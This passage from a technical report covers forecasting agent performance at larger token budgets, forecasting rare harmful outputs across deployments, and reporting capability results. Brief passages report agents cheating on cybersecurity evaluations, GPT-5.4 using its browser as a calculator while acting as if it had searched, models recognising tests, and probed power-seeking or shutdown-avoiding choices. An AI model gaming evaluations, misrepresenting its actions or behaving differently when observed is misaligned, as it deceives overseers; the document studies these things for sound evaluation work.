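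If a run stops at 10 million tokens without succeeding, the forecaster knows only that the agent would have needed more tokens, if it could succeed at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) writes it as min(T, C), where T is the agent's time to success and C is the time at which the run stopped, and uses censored runs to set upper bounds on T. Dropping these runs would leave only the successes that used fewer tokens, making the estimates for long tasks much too low.

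Let s be the share of tasks that the agent cannot do at any budget, and let F(t) be the probability that a task of a given length needs no more than t tokens if the agent can do it. A success at t tokens contributes (1 − s) times the density of F at t to the likelihood. A run that the tester stopped at budget B contributes s + (1 − s) × (1 − F(B)).

Suppose the fitted median is 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, b is 0.85, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is a factor of four. If s is 10%, the forecasts are:

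| Human time | Median tokens needed | Success within 10 million | Success within 100 million | Chance that a task unsolved at 10 million is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 million | 79% | 90% | 48% |
| 4 hours | 6.5 million | 56% | 88% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 21 million | 26% | 78% | 14% |
| 64 hours | 69 million | 7% | 55% | 11% |

A failure at 10 million tokens is good evidence that the agent can't do a one-hour task, but weak evidence that it can't do a 64-hour one. The forecast depends heavily on s, which probably also rises with task length. Failures alone aren't enough to estimate s, because an impossible task and one that needs a billion tokens both end in failure at 10 million. Setting s to zero would probably make the forecast too high, since AISI's time horizons grew much less with budget than its token estimates alone would imply.

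A forecast should also account for why each run ended. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the agent was still working at the 90-minute limit in 79% of the 660 unresolved runs. These runs are censored, meaning that we don't know whether the agent would have succeeded with more time, though most were far from finished, with average partial scores between 0.10 and 0.35 across models. In another 19%, the agent stopped on its own. A larger budget would not have changed those runs unless the harness had told the agent to continue, so a forecast for the same harness should count them as failures at every larger budget.

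Testers can also bias the forecast by stopping runs that look hopeless. The likelihood assumes that stopped runs had the same prospects as other unfinished runs on similar tasks. If testers mostly stop the worst runs, the remaining runs will make long budgets look more useful than they are.

The time a task takes a human predicts token use better when task lengths vary widely than when they are similar. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.32. About 11% of tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. AISI's tasks vary much more in length, which makes the overall trend easier to see but does not remove the scatter around it.

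### Checking AISI's exponent

AISI's fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 could be used for b, but AISI also gives a rule of thumb that implies a higher exponent. The rule is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. If tokens increase 1,000-fold while task length increases 60-fold, the exponent is log 1,000 / log 60, or 1.69. Even the smallest increase that fits the rule, from just under 10,000 tokens to 1 million, gives an exponent of 1.12.

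The figures would roughly agree if AISI had fitted human time as a power of tokens. An exponent of 0.7 would then mean that tokens grow as human time to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If a one-minute task needs 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task would need about 1.7 million. This is only a guess, because AISI has not published its full analysis and its chart shows tokens against human time.

The discrepancy matters for long tasks. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 40-hour task needs 26 million with an exponent of 0.7, 80 million with 1.0 and about 390 million with 1.43. Forecasters should fit the exponent to their own runs, including the censored ones, and show how the forecast changes across the exponent's plausible range.

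### Larger tasks or more compute for the same task

An agent may use more tokens because its task is larger, or because it puts more compute into a task of the same size. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for an increase in the agent's cost relative to what a person would cost for the same task. A larger task can cost more without being done less efficiently, just as a company pays twice as much to hire someone for two weeks instead of one.

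Greenblatt expects cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, as it does for people, and then faster. Beyond some length, an agent might need eight times as much compute to do tasks twice as long. For a more capable model, cost would stay proportional up to longer task lengths. Greenblatt's curves illustrate this hypothesis with invented data.

AISI's results allow a rough test of both proportional growth and the eight-for-two rule, under which eight times the tokens doubles the time horizon. One model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. This was between the roughly 13 hours that proportional growth would have given and the 1.8 hours expected under the eight-for-two rule. An eightfold increase from 50 million to 400 million tokens would raise the horizon from 4 hours to 32 under proportional growth, 14 if the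 measured trend continued, and 8 under the eight-for-two rule.

A forecaster can look for the point where returns begin to fall by plotting the cost of agent runs as a share of what a person would cost for the same work. A rising share on harder tasks would be a warning that returns have begun to fall. The run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of gotree cost $251 and replaced an estimated 2 to 17 weeks of human work. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the run cost between 0.4% and 3% as much as a person. It was expensive by the standards of most benchmarks, mainly because the task was large.

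### Runs longer than those in training

Cheap runs may also stay within the range of run lengths used in training, while expensive ones go beyond it. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, calls continued improvement past that range "compute extrapolation".

Tillman defines the end of the range, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that individually use no more than N. This keeps a few unusually long training runs from changing the definition. Two quantities then describe what happens past N:

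- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If it rises until 20N and no further, the ceiling is 20.
- The slope, p, compares improvement past N with the trend below N. If f is the curve fitted below N, p is the number for which f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N)) equals the performance measured at compute x.

Suppose a model scores 30% at N, and the earlier trend adds 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. If it scores 44% at 10N instead of the expected 50%, then p is 14/20, or 0.7. If it scores 46% at 100N instead of the expected 70%, p falls to 16/40, or 0.4.

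Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had almost no compute extrapolation. A model whose training never rewarded useful work beyond 100,000 tokens might repeat itself or stop when given a million. It might instead keep improving if it had learned habits that still work in longer runs, such as testing its work and summarising what it has tried. Good summaries can make each part of a long run resemble the shorter runs from training. Tillman believes that developers began to achieve this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects better context management and teams of agents to increase the amount of compute that models can use productively.

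Outside testers usually don't know N. If N is 10 million tokens in the two-curve example, all three measurements lie within the training range and provide little evidence about performance at 100 million. A developer could make the forecast much more informative by telling testers the approximate value of N for similar tasks.

### One long run or several announced budgets

A tester can run an agent once with 10 million tokens and read off its score at 1 and 3 million, or run it separately with each budget. The results can differ if the agent knows its budget. An agent with 10 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, while an agent with only 1 million may submit a simple solution early. The single run would then understate performance at small budgets, making the curve of score against tokens too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Separate runs at all three budgets use at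 most 14 million tokens per task instead of 10 million, so checking for this problem adds fairly little compute.

The way testers apply a cutoff can have a similar effect. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing programs that find bugs in code, applied time limits after the runs were complete. It counted a result only if the agent had finished its final version by the cutoff. An agent working under a real limit might have submitted an adequate version sooner.

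Whether announcing a token budget affects a run depends on the agent. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) doubled the output budget on circuit-building tasks from 115,000 to 230,000 tokens, and successes in one setup rose from 1 of 48 runs to 32 of 62. In a small control test, the instructions still stated the lower limit while the software allowed the higher one, and all four runs succeeded, so the actual limit mattered more than the stated one. However, when the software reported the remaining budget during the run, the agent used this information to stop in time.

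Success on a task also doesn't imply skill at planning for a budget. *BAGEN* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the two. In one of its tests, agents often predicted how full a warehouse would be more accurately than a straight-line extrapolation did, but they didn't consistently predict future costs more accurately.

Agents can perform worse with a larger budget, and a curve of the best result so far hides this because it can never fall. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents short, medium and long budgets for a prediction task scored by R², where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. Without extra information about the method, the average score fell from −0.43 with the short budget to −0.71 with the long one. When agents received a description of the interface, it rose from −0.61 to −0.38. More time probably helped agents that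 had a good approach and let the others go further with a bad one.

Plotting each run's final score against the compute it happened to use can't replace any of these tests. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs by the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their compute budget, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But an agent may continue for longer when its work is going well, so forcing another run to use more compute might not raise its score.

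### Runs of up to a billion tokens

MirrorCode can be used to test forecasts against very long runs. In the original study, Epoch AI and METR allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per run, with three runs at each of 30 tasks. Agents can test their code as they work, but Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests until scoring.

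A forecaster could record the share of tests passed at 10 million and 100 million tokens, predict the result at 1 billion, and then check the prediction. That share can rise smoothly while the solve rate stays at zero, because a solution must pass every test. The forecaster therefore needs to know how often nearly complete programs become fully correct. The time limit can also end a run before its tokens run out, and the run is then censored at the tokens it had used. For example, the 19-day MirrorCode run would exceed the leaderboard's seven-day limit. Models may also have seen the original programs in training, and remembered code could make a program quicker to rebuild than its length suggests.

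The early part of a curve can also be misleading in other billion-token runs. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising coding agents on long optimisation problems. The paper's own system, SLA, keeps a record of the code and results outside the agents and starts each piece of work with a fresh context. On four software tasks, SLA trailed the best competing method at 175 million tokens but led at 700 million.

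Changing the number of agents working in parallel had a similar effect. On a task scored by processor cycles, where fewer is better, one working agent reached 1,151 cycles after 250 million tokens, while seven reached only 1,488. At 1 billion tokens, one agent had reached 1,109 and seven had reached 1,113. A straight-line forecast from the first quarter of the budget would have missed most of the seven agents' catch-up. Most of these settings had only one run, so some of the differences may be luck.

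Long runs can also keep using tokens after they stop making progress. In one of the competing systems, the last improvement on a chip-programming task came at 231 million tokens. After that, the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions used no tools. What each agent sees can also matter more as a run goes on. SLA normally shows each working agent only the task, its own assignment and code, and its latest result. Removing this restriction made the solution to the processor task 5 to 11 cycles slower over an extra 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles slower in a full billion-token run. Progress in long runs depends on the harness as well as the model.

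Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, give a simple way to detect such flattening when tasks have a continuous score. If one method makes k independent attempts and another makes m attempts of the same kind, the first gets the best result with probability k/(k + m). A method with twice as many attempts therefore wins two-thirds of the time. If the best result from a 20-million-token run beats the best from a separate 10-million-token run less often than this, the longer run is gaining less than repeated sampling would.

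They applied this comparison to a programming contest with no known best solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour runs of up to 100 million tokens. The agents improved quickly for a few hours, then fell behind the repeated-sampling reference. The best human contestants started more slowly but continued to improve over two weeks. An extrapolation from the agents' first few hours would have been far too optimistic, though this is only one contest and newer models may keep improving for longer.

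### Saving on repeated runs

AISI's optstop tool reduces the number of runs needed at a given token budget, which leaves more money for longer runs, but it does not forecast their results. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool stops testing a task, or a whole group of tasks, when further runs would add little precision. Testers can treat each token budget as a separate group, so that a precise result at 1 million tokens does not end testing at 50 million.

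After each batch of runs, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval for the success rate, a range that contains the rate with 97% probability under the tool's statistical model. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, or has almost stopped shrinking. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before making this comparison, so that it collects more data before stopping.

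Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on pass-or-fail, graded and continuous scores, each at low, middle and high performance. Each of the nine tests had about 200 questions with 10 repetitions. All the planned runs went ahead, and optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so the results at that point could be compared directly with the full results.

| Type of score | Average share of runs saved | Range |
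|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 73.3% | 59–84% |
| Graded categories | 75.0% | 57–92% |
| Continuous | 95.1% | 93–97% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022. These savings came from tests of question answering and writing with older models. A tester who can do only three long agent runs per task has far fewer runs to cut.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The nine main tests never triggered the safeguard for rare successes, although Pilditch tested it separately. A simplified calculation, starting with all success rates equally likely, illustrates the safeguard's effect. If every attempt fails, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 points after 68 attempts, or after 348 with the fivefold multiplier. An agent that succeeds on average once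 in 1,000 attempts would still have a 71% chance of failing all 348.

### A procedure with stopping rules

A tester who wants a forecast at 100 million tokens, and can afford only a few runs that long, could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the harness, verifier and instructions about the budget. Save the complete state of each run, including files and the agent's context, so that it can continue later.

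2. Run every task to 10 million tokens and record when each success occurred. Mark whether each failed run hit the limit, stopped by itself or crashed. Repeat the crashed runs, and use optstop to decide where other repetitions are worthwhile.

3. On a random subset of tasks, make separate runs with announced budgets of 1 and 3 million tokens. If their scores differ clearly from those read off the longer runs, use separate budgets throughout.

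4. Fit a straight line, an S-curve with a ceiling, and the task-length model with censored runs. Write down all three forecasts before buying more compute.

5. Backtest by hiding everything after 1 million tokens and forecasting the score at 10 million. Compare the error with that of the simplest forecast, that nothing improves after the cutoff. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses this baseline when forecasting the rest of a run from its first 5% to 20%. Its main error ratio leaves out runs that never improve after the cutoff, so check separately that the method can predict a plateau.

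6. Continue a random sample of the runs that hit the limit to 100 million tokens, with enough long tasks in the sample to test the task-length model. Don't choose only the promising ones. Refit all three forecasts with the new results.

The tester can stop extending runs once the sample has reached the target budget and gives a precise enough score there. If the target is beyond the longest run, the tester can stop only when the forecasts agree within a margin chosen in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and the method has passed a backtest over a similar increase in budget.

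A flat curve justifies stopping only if enough of the unsuccessful runs have been continued with more compute and still failed. If 62 of 100 tasks are unsolved at 10 million tokens, and a random 30 of those are continued to 100 million tokens without any success, the 95% upper limit on new successes is about 10% of the unsolved tasks, or 6 percentage points on the benchmark. AISI is working on a related rule, the minimum informative budget, based on whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute.

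If the money runs out first, the tester should report the measured score as a lower bound and give the full range of forecasts that still fit the data. In the two-curve example, the forecasts at 1 billion tokens range from 49% to 79%, and averaging them would hide that disagreement.

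## Estimating rare harmful outputs across a whole deployment

If a model gives a harmful output once in every million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of containing one. A billion queries after release will produce about 1,000. A developer can therefore run a fairly large test, see nothing wrong, and release a model that regularly produces harmful outputs.

A deployed model receives queries that weren't in the test. Each has its own chance of producing a harmful output, and a few may have a far higher chance than any test query. This differs from forecasting pass@k, where the tasks stay the same and only the number of attempts grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast how risky the riskiest of these queries will be.

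### Elicitation probabilities

A test that records only whether each output was harmful provides little information if none were. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single output sampled for that query is harmful. If a model complies with a harmful query once in 1,000 outputs, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a test that samples one output would almost always record the query as safe.

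They estimated this probability in three ways:

- The probability of one harmful answer written in advance. The model assigns a probability to every token, so multiplying these gives the result without any sampling. This is cheap but ignores every other wording of the same answer.
- The probability of a key word within that answer, given the words before it. This is just as cheap, but it assumes that the model has already begun to comply.
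- The share of sampled outputs that contain the key word. This is closest to the real risk, but it took 100 outputs per query, or 500 where successes were very rare.

A developer can use elicitation probabilities to calculate three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, a million queries with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 each would produce about ten harmful outputs.

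### Extending the highest scores

The forecast uses only the riskiest queries in the test:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a valid probability.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score higher than each. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
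3. Fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ and a is negative.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and the matching probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The paper prints −b in this formula, but solving the line gives +b.)

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is close to a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of this type. They support this by analogy to scaling laws for training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

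In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 1 in a million at the tenth-highest score and 1 in 10,000 at the highest. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.52, and each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (fitted) |
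| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (fitted) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Averaged over the whole line, this is about 1.3 harmful outputs per million queries. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries account for 63% of the harmful outputs, yet a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of those queries. The forecast is also sensitive to the slope. At 100,000 queries, it would be about 4% if the score rose 30% faster beyond 1,000 queries, and about 0.5% if it rose 30% slower. Errors of that size are common when only ten points determine the line.

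### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude models would give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments usually had 10,000 to 90,000, or 10 to 900 times as many. The log-normal method, used for comparison, fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

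The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must have raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. The extreme-value forecast was too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal one. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

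A smaller experiment, covering deployments of up to 10,000 queries, estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.

Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in different jobs, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller on questions where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer would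 most need a forecast. The average errors there were 14 and 18 points.

### What the forecast assumes

The test queries must resemble the ones users send after release. In these experiments they did, because the researchers drew both from the same pool. Real users may ask about things that no test covers, and their interests change. Jones and colleagues reply that developers can build test sets from past usage or a small beta test, although neither can capture later changes.

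The test must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to show the shape of the tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a much riskier kind. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none of these, so the line would describe only ordinary queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts can fail badly on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the highest score among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250.

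Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast. A tail that curves away from the line can raise or lower the forecast, and a sample that misses some kind of risky query lowers it. Better curve fitting can't correct for the missing queries if common queries reveal little about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

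Finally, the forecast assumes that users do not adapt. People seeking harmful output may learn from refusals and share whatever works, so later queries could be riskier. Jones and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and refitting the line as queries arrive, which would also help with the other assumptions. Monitoring gives useful warning if the highest value climbs gradually, but less if a new kind of query makes it jump.

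### Estimating each probability with fewer samples

Sampling enough outputs to measure a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes a lot of compute, and a forecast needs such measurements for many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then weight each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the copy. This method, called importance sampling, requires access to the model's internals.

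Their results show that testing one output per query can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely token at every step. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Ordinary rewording of a request could change its probability of eliciting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test needs many phrasings as well as many topics.

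Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, with good results. This is much easier than predicting risk across a real deployment, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split probably put versions of the same request in both.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the probability of a rare output, but without access to the model's internals, by breaking it into a series of more common steps. The method finds prompts that pass a low threshold, searches among similar prompts for ones that pass a higher threshold, and multiplies the shares that pass at each stage. If a tenth pass each of three thresholds and a fifth of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or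 1 in 5,000. The paper applies this to excessively long and repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. However, the method generates prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, so the result doesn't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

### Checking forecasts against real deployments

OpenAI has used real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and compared the forecasts with rates measured after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for each type of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast rate. After release, the same grader checks a sample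 of real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories. It filed its first predictions before the release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after improving the method but before looking at the outcomes. Five of the categories show how the results varied (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
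|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Across three releases, the logarithms of forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. A harder test compares the forecast with the assumption that rates stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this assumption on 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better on 8 of 11 such categories.

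The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. If they had reproduced the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

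Simulation also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Outside testers without access to private conversations can use the public WildChat dataset instead, but forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data.

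OpenAI now publishes some of these estimates at release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 0.056% of the model's replies might break the harassment policy before other safeguards acted, and notes that such estimates can have significant biases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

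Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this in the estimate, but that would not help if a new ability created risks that were absent from old conversations. Extreme-value forecasts are meant for failures this rare, but Jones and colleagues, Schwarzer and Niekum, and Angell and colleagues checked theirs against held-out queries, not against a model's behaviour after release.

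## Reporting capability and using it in release decisions

A company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator reviewing that decision, usually works from a report of the tests. If the report gives only a score, the reader can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the testers stopped it too early.

### What a report should contain

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets, describe the test procedure as part of the result, and use the same procedure and the same wide range of compute to compare generations of models. Where possible, evaluators should also say whether a newer model scored higher because it solved new tasks, succeeded more often on old ones or used fewer tokens.

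Small details of the procedure can matter. McFadyen and colleagues limited the total tokens in each run and also set a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens for each call to the model. They used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark, so readers can't compare their scores directly with published ones.

The sheet below shows what a complete report might contain, using an invented model and invented cybersecurity tasks.

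| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, final version before release, highest reasoning effort, refusals of cyber requests switched off |
| Tasks | 100, each taking a skilled person between 10 minutes and 20 hours |
| Attempts | 5 per task, each in a fresh environment |
| Token budget | 30 million per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning; the agent knew the limit |
| Harness | Command line and Python; a summary replaces older turns after 130,000 tokens |
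| Submissions and feedback | Unlimited submissions; the agent learns whether each is correct, and a correct one ends the run |
| Verifier | Exact match with a secret string; testers read all 247 passing runs and failed 2 for cheating |
| Success rate (pass@1) | 22% at 1 million tokens, 31% at 3 million, 41% at 10 million, 44% at 15 million, 49% at 30 million |
| 95% interval at 30 million | 40% to 58% |
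| Reach and reliability | 54 tasks solved at least twice, with success in 89% of attempts at them; 6 more solved once |
| Failed attempts | 255, of which 165 reached the token limit and 90 stopped by themselves |
| Cost | $6 and 13.7 million tokens for an average attempt, $21 for the most expensive, $3,000 in total |
| Slope at the end of the curve | 17 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so still rising |
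| Forecast at 100 million tokens | 55% (S-curve) to 58% (straight line); 46% to 67% with sampling error |
| Backtest | Straight line through the scores at 3 and 10 million tokens gave 50% at 30 million; measured score 49% |

The curve was still rising at 30 million tokens, so 49% is a lower bound. The sheet also shows that, with the same harness, a larger token budget could raise the success rate to at most 82%, because only the 165 attempts that reached the token limit could still have succeeded.

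The testers read every passing run because an agent can sometimes get the answer without doing the task. AISI found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, so a raw count of passes could overstate what a model can do.

### Reducing a curve to one number

People who compare many models often want a single number for each. In July 2026, METR reviewed the options for this number without recommending one. In an invented example that shows how much these options can differ, two agents and a skilled person attempt the same tasks with different amounts of money per task.

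| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 35% | 15% | 0% |
| $10 | 50% | 35% | 0% |
| $100 | 55% | 55% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 75% | 60% |
| $10,000 | 55% | 85% | 95% |

If each curve is straight between these points on a logarithmic axis, METR's measures give the following results.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 50% | 35% |
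| Score at $1,000 | 55% | 75% |
| Score at the plateau | 55% | No plateau found |
| Spending needed to score 50% | $10 | $56 |
| Spending needed to score 70% | Impossible | $560 |
| Points gained from the last tenfold increase | 0 | 10 |
| What a person would cost for the agent's score at $1,000 | $790 | $2,700 |
| Highest spending at which the agent matches a person | $790 | $4,000 |
| Largest saving compared with a person | $700 | $1,700 |
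| Cost advantage over a person at a score of 50% | 63 times | 11 times |

The score at fixed spending is the most common choice. It puts A ahead at $10 and B ahead at $1,000, so the ranking depends on the budget. This measure works well if every curve has flattened by the chosen budget. A low budget can also be useful when a higher one would let all the models solve nearly everything.

Reporting the score at the plateau avoids this choice, but B has no plateau in the tested range. The harness may also cause a plateau. If an agent stops by itself after $100 of work, its curve will be flat from $100 to $1,000, even if more work could have raised its score.

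The spending needed to reach a fixed score shows how fast an ability gets cheaper. But it is infinite for a model that never reaches the score, so it doesn't show whether the model came close. As METR notes, it also misses increases in the scores models can reach, because older models could hardly have achieved some of the new scores at any price.

The slope of the curve shows how much more spending would raise the success rate, but not how high that rate is. A model that goes from 1% to 11% has the same slope as one that goes from 85% to 95% over the same increase in spending. Percentage points may also be the wrong unit when reliability matters. METR suggests using −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. On this scale, going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 90% to 99%, because both cut failures tenfold.

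Another option is to subtract the cost of the agent from the value of its work. If a completed task is worth $1,000, A yields up to $495 per task after costs and B up to $451. If a completed task is worth $100,000, the figures are about $54,900 and $77,000. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much a completed task is worth to the user, so no single ranking in a report is right for all users.

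Human comparisons make a score easier to understand, but they depend on a good measurement of human performance. METR describes tests in Claude Opus 5's system card that compare the model with the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. A pass-or-fail comparison loses information. If the human score were 60%, A would fail even at $10,000, where it scores only 5 points lower, and the result would look the same as a score of zero. Finding how long a person would take to match the agent's score uses more of the data, but testers then need the full curve of human scores over time.

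The highest spending at which an agent matches a person depends on both the agent's curve and the person's. This measure is unstable when the curves have similar slopes, because a small error moves the crossing point a long way. It also has no finite value if the agent is better at every budget. The ratio of human cost to agent cost can still be calculated in that case, though it can change with the chosen score. In the example, A has the larger advantage at a score of 50% but can't reach 70%.

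### Tokens, money or time

Tokens are the easiest unit to record, and token counts don't change when a company changes its prices. They are less useful for comparing models, because a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts. Suppose a company charges $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million for input the model has recently processed, and $25 per million for output. A run with 99 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs $520 at full price. If the discount applies to 90 million of the input tokens, the run costs $115.

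Monetary cost is closer to what a user cares about, but prices fall and may include discounts that others can't get. METR recommends counting all costs, including the cost of any experiments the agent runs. An agent that uses few tokens is still expensive if it trains several models on rented chips.

Elapsed time matters when someone has a deadline or might be caught, but it also depends on how busy the servers are and how many agents work in parallel. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a computer-use test at a simulated time of about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show which model cost less, so a report should use one unit for the axis and give the other two in a table.

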